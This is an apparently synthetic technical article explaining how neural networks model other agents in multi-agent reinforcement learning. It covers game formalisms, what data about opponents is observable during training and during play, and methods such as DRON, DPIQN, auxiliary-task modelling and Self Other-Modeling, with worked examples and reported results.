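# How neural networks model other agents' behaviour, and what they must be allowed to observe

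## Agents, trajectories and levels of access

Opponent modelling is the study of how a program can predict what other decision-makers will do, whether they are programs, robots or people. The name goes back to early work on chess, and researchers still use it even when the "opponent" is a teammate. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of several decades of this work, defines a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its class of behaviour.

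Some researchers were using neural networks as that function by 2000, and since about 2016 a line of work has used deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. A network needs examples to learn from and an input to work on after training. Both depend on what can be observed, which might include the other agent's moves, what it sees, or the whole board. Methods make different assumptions about this, and a method that works under one assumption may be useless under another.

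### The game

The usual formal setting is the partially observable stochastic game. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid with walls. At each step both move one cell north, south, east or west. An agent that enters a food cell alone earns 1, and if both enter together they earn 0.5 each. Neither can see through walls or beyond a fixed radius.

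In symbols, such a game is a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A^i\}, P, \{r^i\}, \{O^i\}, \{\Omega^i\}, \gamma \rangle$:

- $I$ is the set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation, which on the grid means the positions of agents, walls and food, and which food is already gone.
- $A^i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. The actions of all agents at one step form the joint action $a$.
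- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $r^i$ is the reward function of agent $i$, which turns states and joint actions into numbers.
- $O^i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $\Omega^i(o^i \mid s', a)$ is the probability of each one, given the new state and the joint action that led to it.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

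The definition varies between papers. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) combines transitions and observations into a single set of probabilities and adds a distribution over starting states. For opponent modelling, it matters whether observations can depend on actions. In the tuple above, an observation can depend on the joint action, so one agent may directly see what another has just done. In Petran and Edelkamp's version, it depends only on the state, so an agent learns of its rival's move only from where the rival ends up.

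Every agent sees the complete state under full observability, but only part of it under partial observability, and different agents may see different parts. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish partial observability from incomplete information, where the agents lack common knowledge of the game. An agent may also not know how another agent behaves, even when it sees the complete state. For example, a chess player sees the whole board but does not know how the opponent chooses moves.

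### Policies, returns and learning

The controlled agent is the one in training, the one that builds a model of the others. It carries the superscript 1. The modelled agents carry the superscript $-1$, as if they were a single agent. A policy $\pi^1(a^1_t \mid h^1_t)$ gives the probability of each action for what the agent has observed so far, $h^1_t$. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of one agent's observations and actions over an episode:

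$$\tau^{-1} = (o^{-1}_0, a^{-1}_0, o^{-1}_1, a^{-1}_1, \ldots)$$

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually discounted: $G^1 = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r^1_{t+1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

The controlled agent learns its policy by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. It acts and collects rewards without being told which action was right, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Some algorithms estimate the expected return after each possible action (its Q-value) and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the action probabilities directly, and many of these, called actor-critic methods, also estimate how good the current situation is to guide the adjustment. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute the policy and the estimates. Training can take millions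 of steps, so most of it happens in simulators, where the designer can record everything.

### When a model is worth having

Suppose there is only one other agent and its policy never changes. Then the controlled agent has no special need to model it. If the state is fully observable and the other agent reacts only to the current state, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a^1$ is

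$$P'(s' \mid s, a^1) = \sum_{a^{-1}} \pi^{-1}(a^{-1} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^1, a^{-1}),$$

and this defines an ordinary single-agent problem. The other agent has become part of the environment, like wind or friction. Partial observability complicates the bookkeeping, since the hidden state now includes whatever the other agent remembers, but the principle survives.

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) uses a common setup for the case where the controlled agent may meet any of several policies. The modelled agent follows one of $K$ fixed policies, drawn uniformly at random at the start of each episode and kept until the end. The controlled agent tries to maximise its average return over all $K$ policies, but it is never told which policy $k$ it is facing. The best action can depend on $k$, because a good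 response to one policy may be a bad response to another.

One can still treat this as a single-agent problem by making $k$ a hidden part of the state, so that working out $k$ is part of playing well. Bernstein and colleagues did something close to this in an algorithm where an agent's belief covers pairs of a possible state and a possible plan for the other agents.

An opponent that is also learning makes the problem harder, because the environment changes while the controlled agent adapts to it. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a stationary environment for their convergence guarantees. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) groups the responses into five categories: ignoring the change, forgetting old experience, preparing replies to a target set of opponents, learning a model of the opponent, and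 reasoning about how the opponent reasons (theory of mind).

### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In a small example, an agent plays ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Before the first round, a fair coin flip determines whether the opponent will play rock every time or paper every time.

| Controlled agent's strategy | Return against rock | Return against paper | Average |
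|---|---|---|---|
| Paper every round | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Paper in round one, then the winning reply | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Winning reply from the start (type known in advance) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Paper is the best choice for an agent that cannot tell the two types apart. Identifying the type after round one adds 4.5 points, half a point less than knowing it from the start.

The agent can score 9.5 without seeing the opponent's hand. Paper scores 1 against rock and 0 against paper, so the first payoff reveals the opponent's type. A network that took only observations and its own past actions as input would lack this information unless the observations included the payoff.

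If the agent can observe neither the payoffs nor the opponent's actions, it learns nothing about the opponent's type during play. Paper remains the best choice in every round, earning an average of 0.5 per round, or 5 over ten rounds, and no network can do better. Full records of the opponent's play during training would not help. The agent could learn from them that two types exist and how to beat each, but not which one it is currently facing.

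The gain also depends on the opponent being consistent. If the opponent instead tosses a coin every round to choose between rock and paper, always playing paper still averages 5, but the agent cannot do better by watching past rounds. This opponent follows one fixed policy, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment.

The example also doesn't show that the agent needs an explicit model. A policy with a memory could learn the rule "if paper ties in round one, switch to scissors" without predicting anything about the opponent. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling. Experiments are needed to determine whether explicit prediction improves a policy that already has a good memory.

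Current research includes much larger versions of the same problem. In *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), an agent faces an opponent whose level of rationality it does not know, and must choose from a fixed library of policies based on its own local history.

### Encoders and decoders

Many neural methods split the model in two. An encoder turns its input $x$ into an embedding $z_t$, a short vector that summarises what the network has inferred about the modelled agent up to step $t$. A decoder then predicts some target $y_t$ from the embedding:

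$$z_t = f_{\text{enc}}(x_{1:t}), \qquad \hat{y}_t = f_{\text{dec}}(z_t).$$

Training reduces the error between the prediction $\hat{y}_t$ and the true $y_t$. When the target is the modelled agent's action, this is called action reconstruction. The usual error measure is then $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the decoder gave to the action taken. The error is about 0.69 for $q = 0.5$ and about 0.11 for $q = 0.9$. The controlled agent's policy takes the embedding as an extra input, $\pi^1(a^1_t \mid o^1_t, z_t)$. In rock-paper-scissors, the embedding could be a single number, the probability that the opponent is the rock type.

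After training, the policy needs the embedding but not the decoder's prediction, so the designer can discard the decoder. Any such method therefore needs the data about the other agent in both the encoder's input $x$ and the decoder's target $y$ during training, but only the data in $x$ during use.

### What is visible, when, and over what span

Access assumptions differ first in what the controlled agent, or its designer, can see. This may include the full state, the modelled agent's actions, its observations, and its goal or identity. Access to one of these doesn't guarantee access to the others. A poker player sees a rival's bets but not the cards behind them, and so observes the rival's actions without its observations. A robot soccer player may see the whole field and still have to infer from the ball's movement that somebody has passed it. Some methods assume that the other agent is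 always pursuing a goal from a predefined list. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call such a list a goal library and object that many environments don't provide one. Identity means the label $k$, which Papoudakis and colleagues withhold even in training.

The timing of access matters as much. Training-time access covers data about the modelled agent that is available while the networks learn, while execution-time access covers what the finished system still requires. In Petran and Edelkamp's foraging agent, for example, the opponent model takes only the agent's own fogged observations as input, but its training labels come from the complete game states. After each training episode, a program works backwards through these states, finds the food that the opponent reached next, and labels the preceding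 steps with that cell. The finished agent doesn't need these labels, but it starts each game with a map of estimated food and opponent positions that the designers fill in from the true opening state. Information described as "local" can therefore include more than the agent has observed itself.

Training-time access is a much weaker requirement, since a simulator records everything anyway. But someone must still have records of opponents like those the agent will later meet, and a real adversary is unlikely to share a log of what it saw.

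Settings also differ in how long an agent has to learn about its opponents. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues distinguish single-episode modelling, where the agent may face a new opponent each episode and has only that episode to work it out, from cross-episode modelling, where it meets the same evolving opponents repeatedly and can carry evidence over. The distinction depends partly on how an episode is defined. If the ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors count as one episode, the agent that earns 9.5 is doing single-episode modelling, but if each round is an episode, the same agent needs memory across episodes.

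### Full observability and trajectory access

The assumption that the controlled agent sees the whole state is easily confused with the assumption that it receives the other agent's trajectory, but either can hold without the other.

| | Other agent's trajectory not supplied | Other agent's trajectory supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole state visible** | Soccer from overhead: positions are plain, but passes need inference | Chess: both players see the board and every move |
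| **Part of the state visible** | Foraging in fog | Foraging in fog, with a link that relays the rival's observations and actions |

If every agent sees the whole state, the controlled agent already has half of the other agent's trajectory, because the other agent's observations are the state itself. But the state does not always reveal the other agent's actions. On the foraging grid, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. If an agent in a corner does not move, it tried one of two blocked directions, and even a perfect view of the grid will not show which.

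Conversely, a relayed trajectory may not reveal the state. Parts of the state may be hidden from both agents, and Huh and Mohapatra note that even the pooled observation histories of all agents can fail to determine it. A trajectory can also contain a lot of information unrelated to the other agent's behaviour. In one of Papoudakis and colleagues' test games, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. As an upper reference point, the researchers train a version of the controlled agent that receives the modelled agent's trajectory during play. In this game, that trajectory includes the controlled agent's own colour, which it needs to identify its landmark, so a high return does not prove good opponent modelling.

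The literature blurs the distinction between access to other agents' trajectories and full observability. Papoudakis and colleagues write that earlier neural methods assume either direct access to trajectories during execution or fully observable test environments, and they put MeLIBA, a 2021 method by Zintgraf and colleagues, in the fully observable group. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues list MeLIBA among methods that all assume full access to opponents' trajectories during execution. The two descriptions are equivalent in a game where states and actions are both public, which is probably why they came to be used interchangeably. The word "trajectory" adds to the confusion because Huh and Mohapatra, among others, use it for a sequence of states and actions rather than a sequence of one agent's observations and actions.

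In practice, full observability requires sensors that can capture the full state. Trajectory access usually requires the other agent's cooperation or a communication link. If the trajectory includes observations, it usually also requires some knowledge of how the other agent perceives the world. *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (2023) calls constant access to an opponent's states or observations unrealistic because the opponent is not cooperating and each agent has a limited field of view.

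### Where the field stood in 2018

Albrecht and Stone use the term policy reconstruction for methods that rebuild another agent's decision-making from its observed actions. The oldest example is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player assumes the other will choose actions with the frequencies seen so far. Albrecht and Stone contrast policy reconstruction with type-based reasoning, which starts from a list of complete candidate policies and uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards those that best predicted the observed actions. Type-based reasoning can be very quick, as in rock-paper-scissors, but it can fail badly if no policy on the list resembles the real opponent's.

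Both approaches rely on observed actions. The survey excludes the task of recognising actions from raw sensor data and assumes the modelling agent can identify them. Only 8 of the 29 entries in its table of policy-reconstruction work deal with partial observability, which Albrecht and Stone listed as an open problem. They noted that most work on it had focused on poker and similar games, and that existing methods often needed domain knowledge to derive the probability of each observation. In an early attempt to deal with missing actions, Ledezma and colleagues (2009) trained one classifier on recorded robot soccer games to infer the action just taken from two successive states, and another to predict the next action from the first one's output.

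Neural methods replace much of this hand-supplied knowledge with training data, but they differ in how much access they need. Some predict an opponent's actions while the controlled agent learns to act, and some use the controlled agent's own policy to infer another agent's goal. Others summarise an agent's policy from recorded episodes, or use graph networks to predict several agents at once. Still others focus on adapting to unfamiliar, changing or deceptive opponents. Some later methods train with full records but act on local observations, while others do without records of the other agent's actions or learn which of that agent's features are worth predicting.

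## Predicting an opponent's actions while learning to act

The best action can depend on the opponent, so an agent's Q-values should too. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced a neural network for this purpose, the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON). Other researchers then made action prediction a standard part of such networks, so the agent learns to predict its opponent's actions while it learns to play.

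### Q-values that depend on the opponent

DRON extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for every action. A DQN agent keeps a memory of past steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a^1$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and trains on random samples from it. For each sample, training reduces the squared error

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a^1)\right)^2,$$

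where $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ is the target: the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the network currently estimates it.

When another agent is present, the value of an action is an average over what that agent might do:

$$Q(s, a^1 \mid \pi^{-1}) = \sum_{a^{-1}} \pi^{-1}(a^{-1} \mid s)\, Q(s, a^1, a^{-1}).$$

An ordinary DQN can learn this average if the opponent's policy never changes. If the policy differs from game to game, the DQN still has only one estimate per state and action, which blends the values for the different policies.

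DRON's main network turns the state into a hidden vector $h^s$, and a second network turns a few features of the opponent's past behaviour into a hidden vector $h^o$. He and colleagues tried two ways of combining these vectors. DRON-concat concatenates them, and the remaining layers compute Q-values from the result. Those layers must learn how the opponent affects the value of each action.

DRON-MoE builds in more structure, using a mixture of experts. It has $K$ expert networks, each of which computes a full set of Q-values from $h^s$ alone. A gating network turns $h^o$ into $K$ positive weights that sum to 1, and the final Q-value is the weighted average:

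$$w = \text{softmax}\big(f(W^o h^o + b^o)\big), \qquad Q(s, a^1) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, Q_i(h^s, a^1).$$

Here $W^o$ and $b^o$ are learned parameters, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and softmax is the standard way to turn arbitrary numbers into weights. The formula has the same form as the average over opponent actions, but no expert is tied to a particular action. He and colleagues used two to four experts and intended each to capture one type of opponent strategy.

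Suppose there are two experts and the agent can advance or hold:

| | Advance | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expert 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | **0.55** | 0.25 |

The agent holds when the experts' weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and advances when they are 0.3 and 0.7. The state is the same in both cases, and only the opponent's features differ. The agent switches from holding to advancing when expert 1's weight falls below 0.6.

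The gating network can learn these weights without labels for opponent type. Suppose the agent holds, expecting 0.50, and the target turns out to be 0.1. Training then lowers the estimate for holding, partly by lowering the experts' own values and partly by moving weight from expert 1, whose estimate was 0.6, to expert 2, whose estimate was 0.1. Over many games, the network comes to give the experts similar weights for opponents with similar features.

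### Implicit and explicit models

Later papers often describe DRON as a network that predicts actions. Papoudakis and colleagues write that it learns to reconstruct the modelled agent's actions. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) also describe its opponent network as trained to predict actions, and they adapted it as a baseline for their work on inferring goals.

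The basic model from He and colleagues learns only from errors in its Q-values and has no output for the opponent's action. They could also attach another output to $h^o$ and train it to predict either the opponent's action or its type, so that errors in this prediction also adjusted the opponent network.

Explicit models of another agent make predictions that one can check against what the agent did, whereas implicit models store information about the agent in another structure, such as a set of Q-values. Albrecht and Stone class DRON as implicit. They suggest that implicit modelling may use the links between modelling and planning more naturally, since it merges the two. An explicit model is easier to inspect, and different planning algorithms can use it.

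He and colleagues preferred implicit models for practical reasons. An explicit model may need very many examples before it is useful, and it is not always clear how a policy should use an unreliable prediction. They thought explicit models were better suited to games with hidden information, where it is clear what the agent needs to know, such as the opponent's cards in poker.

DRON with the extra output falls between the two. It makes a prediction that can be checked, but its Q-values depend on the hidden vector rather than on that prediction.

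### What action prediction did for DRON

He et al. tested all these versions on a soccer game and a trivia game. The soccer game is played on a 6-by-9 grid with one player on each side. A player scores by carrying the ball into the opponent's goal, and loses the ball by moving into the same square as the other player. The opponent follows hand-written rules and picks an offensive or defensive mode at random for each game.

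The trivia game is quiz bowl, in which a moderator reads a question and the players compete to buzz in and answer first. Clues get easier as the question goes on, so waiting improves the chance of answering correctly but gives the opponent more time to buzz first. A separate network supplies the agent's answers, and DRON only decides when to buzz. The agent gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 5 for a wrong one. The opponents' behaviour comes from records of 3,610 users of an online quiz site, covering about 37,700 questions.

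The table gives average rewards. The soccer figures cover the last ten rounds of training.

| | Soccer, basic | Soccer, with action prediction | Soccer, with type prediction | Quiz bowl, basic | Quiz bowl, with action prediction | Quiz bowl, with type prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRON-concat | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.672 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
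| DQN | 0.616 | – | – | 0.95 | – | – |

Action prediction helped DRON-concat slightly in soccer and much more in quiz bowl, where DRON-concat with action prediction got the best score of all. It did not help DRON-MoE in soccer, and it lowered DRON-MoE's quiz bowl score by 0.29. He and colleagues suggest this is because DRON-MoE already groups opponents by how they affect the Q-values, and the grouping that best predicts actions may be different. Predicting the opponent's type hurt DRON-MoE less, and worked best with four experts, the same as the number of opponent types the researchers had defined.

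How much did the opponent model itself contribute? In soccer, it is hard to tell. He and colleagues broke the results down by the opponent's mode, and added two DQN agents that had each trained against one mode only:

| Opponent's mode | DQN, offensive only | DQN, defensive only | DQN, both | DRON-concat | DRON-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.897 | −0.272 | 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
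| Defensive | 0.480 | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.486 |

DRON comes close to the specialist's score in both modes, but so does the DQN trained only against the offensive opponent. If the modes are equally common, this DQN averages 0.689 without an opponent model, slightly more than either version of DRON. An agent that always knew the mode and switched between the two specialists would average 0.701, so the game offers very little reward for recognising the opponent. DRON may outperform the DQN trained on both modes simply because it learned better from a mixed set of opponents.

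Quiz bowl is better evidence. The plain DQN did well against the largest group, people who buzz after hearing 25–50% of the question, but badly against those who wait. Against people who buzz in the last quarter, it averaged −1.01, while DRON-concat averaged 0.81 and DRON-MoE 0.56. The DQN buzzed too early with a wrong answer on 30% of these questions, compared with 19% and 22% for the two DRONs. A patient opponent gives the agent time to hear more clues, but only the DRON agents had the information to use that time.

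That information came from features the researchers chose by hand. In soccer, these are the frequencies of five kinds of opponent move (such as approaching the agent or retreating to its own goal), the latest move and action, and how often the agent has lost the ball to the opponent. The agent also sees the whole state. In quiz bowl, the features are the number of questions the opponent has answered, its average buzz position and its error rate. Each question is an episode, but the features carry over from earlier questions, so the agent doesn't have to work out its opponent from scratch. DRON needs these features after training as well as during it, so someone has to keep observing the opponent and know which statistics are worth computing.

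### Making prediction part of the network

Hong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped the hand-made features and required action prediction. Their network, DPIQN, receives the last 12 images of the game. Shared image-processing layers feed two branches. One produces a vector $h^Q$ for the agent's own decision, and the other produces a vector $h^{PI}$, which Hong and colleagues call policy features.

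A further layer turns the policy features, $h^{PI}$, into a probability for each action the other agent might take next, and training compares these probabilities with the action that agent took. The network also multiplies $h^{PI}$ element by element with $h^Q$, the features from the agent's own branch, and computes the Q-values from the product. A policy feature near zero therefore leaves the matching feature in $h^Q$ with little effect on the Q-values.

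The two errors add up to one loss:

$$L = \lambda L^Q + L^{PI}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L^{PI}}}.$$

$L^Q$ is the usual DQN error. $L^{PI}$ is the action-reconstruction error $-\log q$, averaged over the sample. With several other agents, the network has a separate prediction output for each one and averages their errors, but it still has a single vector of policy features.

The weight $\lambda$ makes the network learn about the other agent first. Each player in this soccer game has five actions, so an untrained network gives each action a probability of about 0.2, which makes $L^{PI}$ about 1.61 and $\lambda$ about 0.79. Once the network gives the true action a probability of 0.9, $L^{PI}$ is about 0.11 and $\lambda$ about 3.1, so the Q-value error has nearly four times its initial weight. If the other agent's moves are partly random, $L^{PI}$ cannot fall to zero and $\lambda$ stays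 smaller.

A recurrent version, DRPIQN, takes one image at a time and has a memory layer that carries information from step to step. Hong and colleagues designed it for partial observability, but every image in their experiments shows the entire field, and the hidden information is the other player's intention.

The experiments use soccer on a similar grid, again with an opponent that is offensive or defensive at random. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. After training against both modes, the average rewards over 100,000 games were:

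| | Random mode | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.063 | −0.850 | 0.000 |
| DQN with memory | 0.028 | −0.025 | 0.168 |
| DPIQN | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| DRPIQN | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

Action prediction probably doesn't explain most of the very large gap between DPIQN and the DQN. Hong and colleagues also trained DPIQN with and without the prediction loss and the adaptive weight. All three versions they compared ended up averaging about 0.8 during training, when agents still make some random moves, though the full version got there much faster and with steadier Q-value errors. If the network reaches the same level without the prediction loss, something else separates it from the DQN, perhaps the extra branch and the multiplication. The DQN baseline is also surprisingly weak. He and colleagues' DQN averaged 0.616 in a very similar game, although it received 15 numbers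 describing the state instead of images.

Games with two players on each side also raise the question of which other agents to model. In these games, the plain DQN averaged −0.152 and the DQN with memory averaged −0.031.

| Agents modelled | DPIQN | DRPIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate and opponents | 0.761 | 0.695 |
| Opponents only | 0.645 | 0.714 |
| Teammate only | 0.233 | 0.854 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that modelling some of the agents is enough, but modelling only the teammate gave both the best result and the worst, depending on whether the network had a memory. Rewards were still rising when training stopped, so unfinished training may explain some of these differences. Averaging over 100,000 test games cannot show how much a second training run would have differed.

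In another test, the teammate was itself a DQN that was still learning. The team with DPIQN averaged a reward of 0.829, against 0.529 for a team of two DQNs. The DPIQN agent ran forward to support its teammate's attacks, while in the all-DQN team the player without the ball tended to stand still. Hong and colleagues also let the rule-based opponent change its mode every 4 to 10 steps, which it had never done in training. In the one-on-one game, DPIQN's reward fell only to 0.909 and DRPIQN's to 0.947.

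Once trained, DPIQN needs less access than DRON. Training requires a record of the other agents' true actions to compute $L^{PI}$, but afterwards the policy features come from the images alone, which must still show the whole field.

### Agent modelling as an auxiliary task

DPIQN's prediction loss is an auxiliary task, something extra a network learns to predict in the hope that this will improve the layers it shares with the main task. The network receives an action label at every step, whereas in Hong and colleagues' soccer game it receives a reward only at the end. The shared layers therefore get much more frequent feedback about which parts of the image matter.

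Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to actor-critic learning. They tested two designs based on A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and pool their updates. AMS-A3C adds an output that predicts the other agent's action from the same layers that compute the policy and the value estimate. The policy does not take this prediction as input, so learning to predict can affect the policy only by changing the shared layers. Like DPIQN, AMF-A3C multiplies the agent's own features by a separate vector of policy features.

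Both use the loss

$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i L_{\text{AM}_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of other agents, $L_{\text{AM}_i}$ is the average of $-\log q$ over agent $i$'s actions, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much predicting that agent counts. Here the weight falls on the prediction error, and the researchers choose it by hand.

The first test was a transport task, in which two agents must grasp an object from both sides and carry it to a goal. The teammate was either hesitant (moving partly at random) or stubborn (preferring a particular path). With the hesitant teammate, $\lambda$ made little difference. With the stubborn one, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1 worked best, as did one that started at 1 and shrank quickly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suspect that the stubborn teammate was easy to learn, so more weight on predicting it only distracted from learning the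 policy. Hong and colleagues' adaptive weight is based on similar reasoning.

Over ten training runs, both designs eventually earned more reward than plain A3C and were more stable. All three learned at a similar pace for the first 30,000 episodes. AMS-A3C's advantage became statistically significant after 60,000 episodes with the hesitant teammate and 90,000 with the stubborn one.

The second test was a two-player version of Pommerman, a game in which players drop bombs and try to avoid the flames. In five runs of 6 million games each against a rule-based opponent, AMS-A3C was significantly better than A3C after 3.5 million games, and AMF-A3C was significantly better after 5.5 million. Both learned to block the opponent's way so that it stood in the path of its own flames, which A3C did not learn to do.

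AMS-A3C did at least as well as AMF-A3C, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from training the shared layers and that passing opponent features to the policy added little. The access assumptions resemble DPIQN's. The agent saw the entire board, and training used the other agent's observed actions as labels. Each run had only one other agent, which did not learn and followed a fixed, partly random set of rules. The learning agent therefore had no unknown type to identify, so in principle it did not need a model of the other agent.

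The same objection applies more strongly to *Double Deep Q-Learning in Opponent Modeling* (Tao and Doe, 2022), which reused DRON's mixture in two simple movement games. Its features are the opponent's last action and the frequency of each of the opponent's five actions. The mixture scored higher on average in both games (−5.2 against −7.2 in one, −0.2 against −2.9 in the other). But the opponent in each game was a single trained network with frozen parameters, so the experts had no different strategies to tell apart.

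### What later methods kept

The most durable idea has been DPIQN's use of the other agent's actions as targets during training and a hidden vector to inform the policy when it acts. Papoudakis and colleagues kept both parts but changed the encoder's input to the controlled agent's local information. They also prevented errors in the policy from adjusting the encoder, whereas DPIQN and AMS-A3C allow this.

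Later work has mostly dropped DRON's hand-made features. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues object that these features are hard to scale to complex environments and that DRON works only with DQN. They keep the mixture of experts, though their experts differ in what they predict about the other agent.

Whether an auxiliary loss helps seems to depend on the task. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues added outputs to an ordinary policy network without memory to predict the opponents' actions and observations, as well as future states and rewards. In a chasing game, these outputs raised the agent's reward when distant opponents were hidden, but not when all of them were visible. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues did find gains on fully visible boards, although the games and algorithms differ. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained to predict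 other players' positions and inventories did worse in almost all cases than agents without the extra loss.

One possible cause is that agents often act at random while they are still learning, and a network trained to predict random actions may learn useless features. For this reason, *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a loss for predicting teammates' actions but blocks it from adjusting the encoder. The prediction is then no longer an auxiliary task in Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' sense, because it cannot improve the shared layers.

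The order of learning is still a problem. Petran and Edelkamp found that when their opponent model and Q-network started training together, the model's early predictions were little better than noise. The Q-network learned to ignore them and rarely used them again once they had improved. Hong and colleagues' adaptive weight addresses a similar problem by prioritising prediction early in training. Petran and Edelkamp instead train the opponent model in advance, on games between simple rule-based agents.

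Some later methods use the prediction during play, which can change what they must observe. *BRExIt* (2022) trains opponent prediction as an auxiliary task and then uses the predicted moves in a tree search, where the agent looks ahead through possible continuations of the game. An implicit model could not do this, because the search requires predictions of the opponent's likely moves. In *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023), the agent continues to train its shared layers on the prediction loss after deployment to adjust to new opponents. It must therefore observe their true actions during use as well, which DPIQN did not require.

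*Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning via Action Inference* (2026) gets round this by estimating the actions. A separate network trains in advance on recorded games to infer which actions led from one observation to the next. During play, it passes its estimate of everyone's last action to the agent as an extra input.

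## Inferring another agent's goal with one's own policy

An agent that can already pursue several goals can also predict another agent's behaviour by considering what it would do in that agent's place. Raileanu and colleagues turned this into a method called Self Other-Modeling (SOM). When the other player moves, the agent works out which goal would have led its own policy to make that move. The idea comes from cognitive science, where some researchers think people understand others by running their own decision-making from the other person's position.

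### One network, two modes

SOM is meant for two-player games in which neither player can see the other's goal and the rewards depend on both goals. The policy network takes three inputs: the state, the agent's own goal $z_{\text{self}}$ and a guess $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ at the other player's goal. In acting mode, it computes action probabilities and a value estimate from

$$f(s_{\text{self}},\, z_{\text{self}},\, \tilde z_{\text{other}};\, \theta).$$

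After the other player moves, the agent runs the same network, with the same parameters $\theta$, in inference mode:

$$f(s_{\text{other}},\, \tilde z_{\text{other}},\, z_{\text{self}};\, \theta).$$

The state now marks the other player as the one to act, and the two goals are swapped, so the output is what the agent would do in the other player's position if it had the guessed goal. The agent computes the usual action-prediction error, $-\log q$, for the move it has just seen, then adjusts the guess by gradient descent with $\theta$ held fixed, usually taking ten steps per move. The guess starts each episode with equal weight on every goal, and $\theta$ changes only at the end of the episode, when A3C updates the policy.

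In inference mode, the swap puts the agent's true goal in the slot for the other player's guess at that goal. This implicitly simplifies the problem by treating the other player as if it already knew the goal.

A goal in these games is one item on a short list. The network receives it as a vector with a 1 for that item and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent makes small changes, and no small change leads from one such vector to another. In inference mode, SOM therefore turns a score $\ell_k$ for each goal into a blended vector, using the Gumbel-Softmax distribution from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016):

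$$y_k = \frac{\exp((\ell_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here $g_k$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. The noise makes the vector act like a random draw from the list. Without it, scores that give 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1 give 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. The second vector is close to a definite choice, but it still changes smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can reach them. When choosing its own next move, the agent gives the network a plain vector for the highest-scoring goal instead of the blend.

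### Two moves to the left

Suppose the other player has one of two possible goals, A or B. The agent's own policy would move left with probability 0.8 under goal A and 0.3 under goal B. The other player moves left twice.

| | Probability of moving left | Likelihood of two left moves | Bayesian posterior, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Goal B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

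SOM updates its guess by following the gradient of the likelihood, which points towards A after each left move. The number and size of the updates determine how far the guess moves. Bayes' rule would instead multiply each goal's prior probability by its likelihood and rescale the results to sum to 1.

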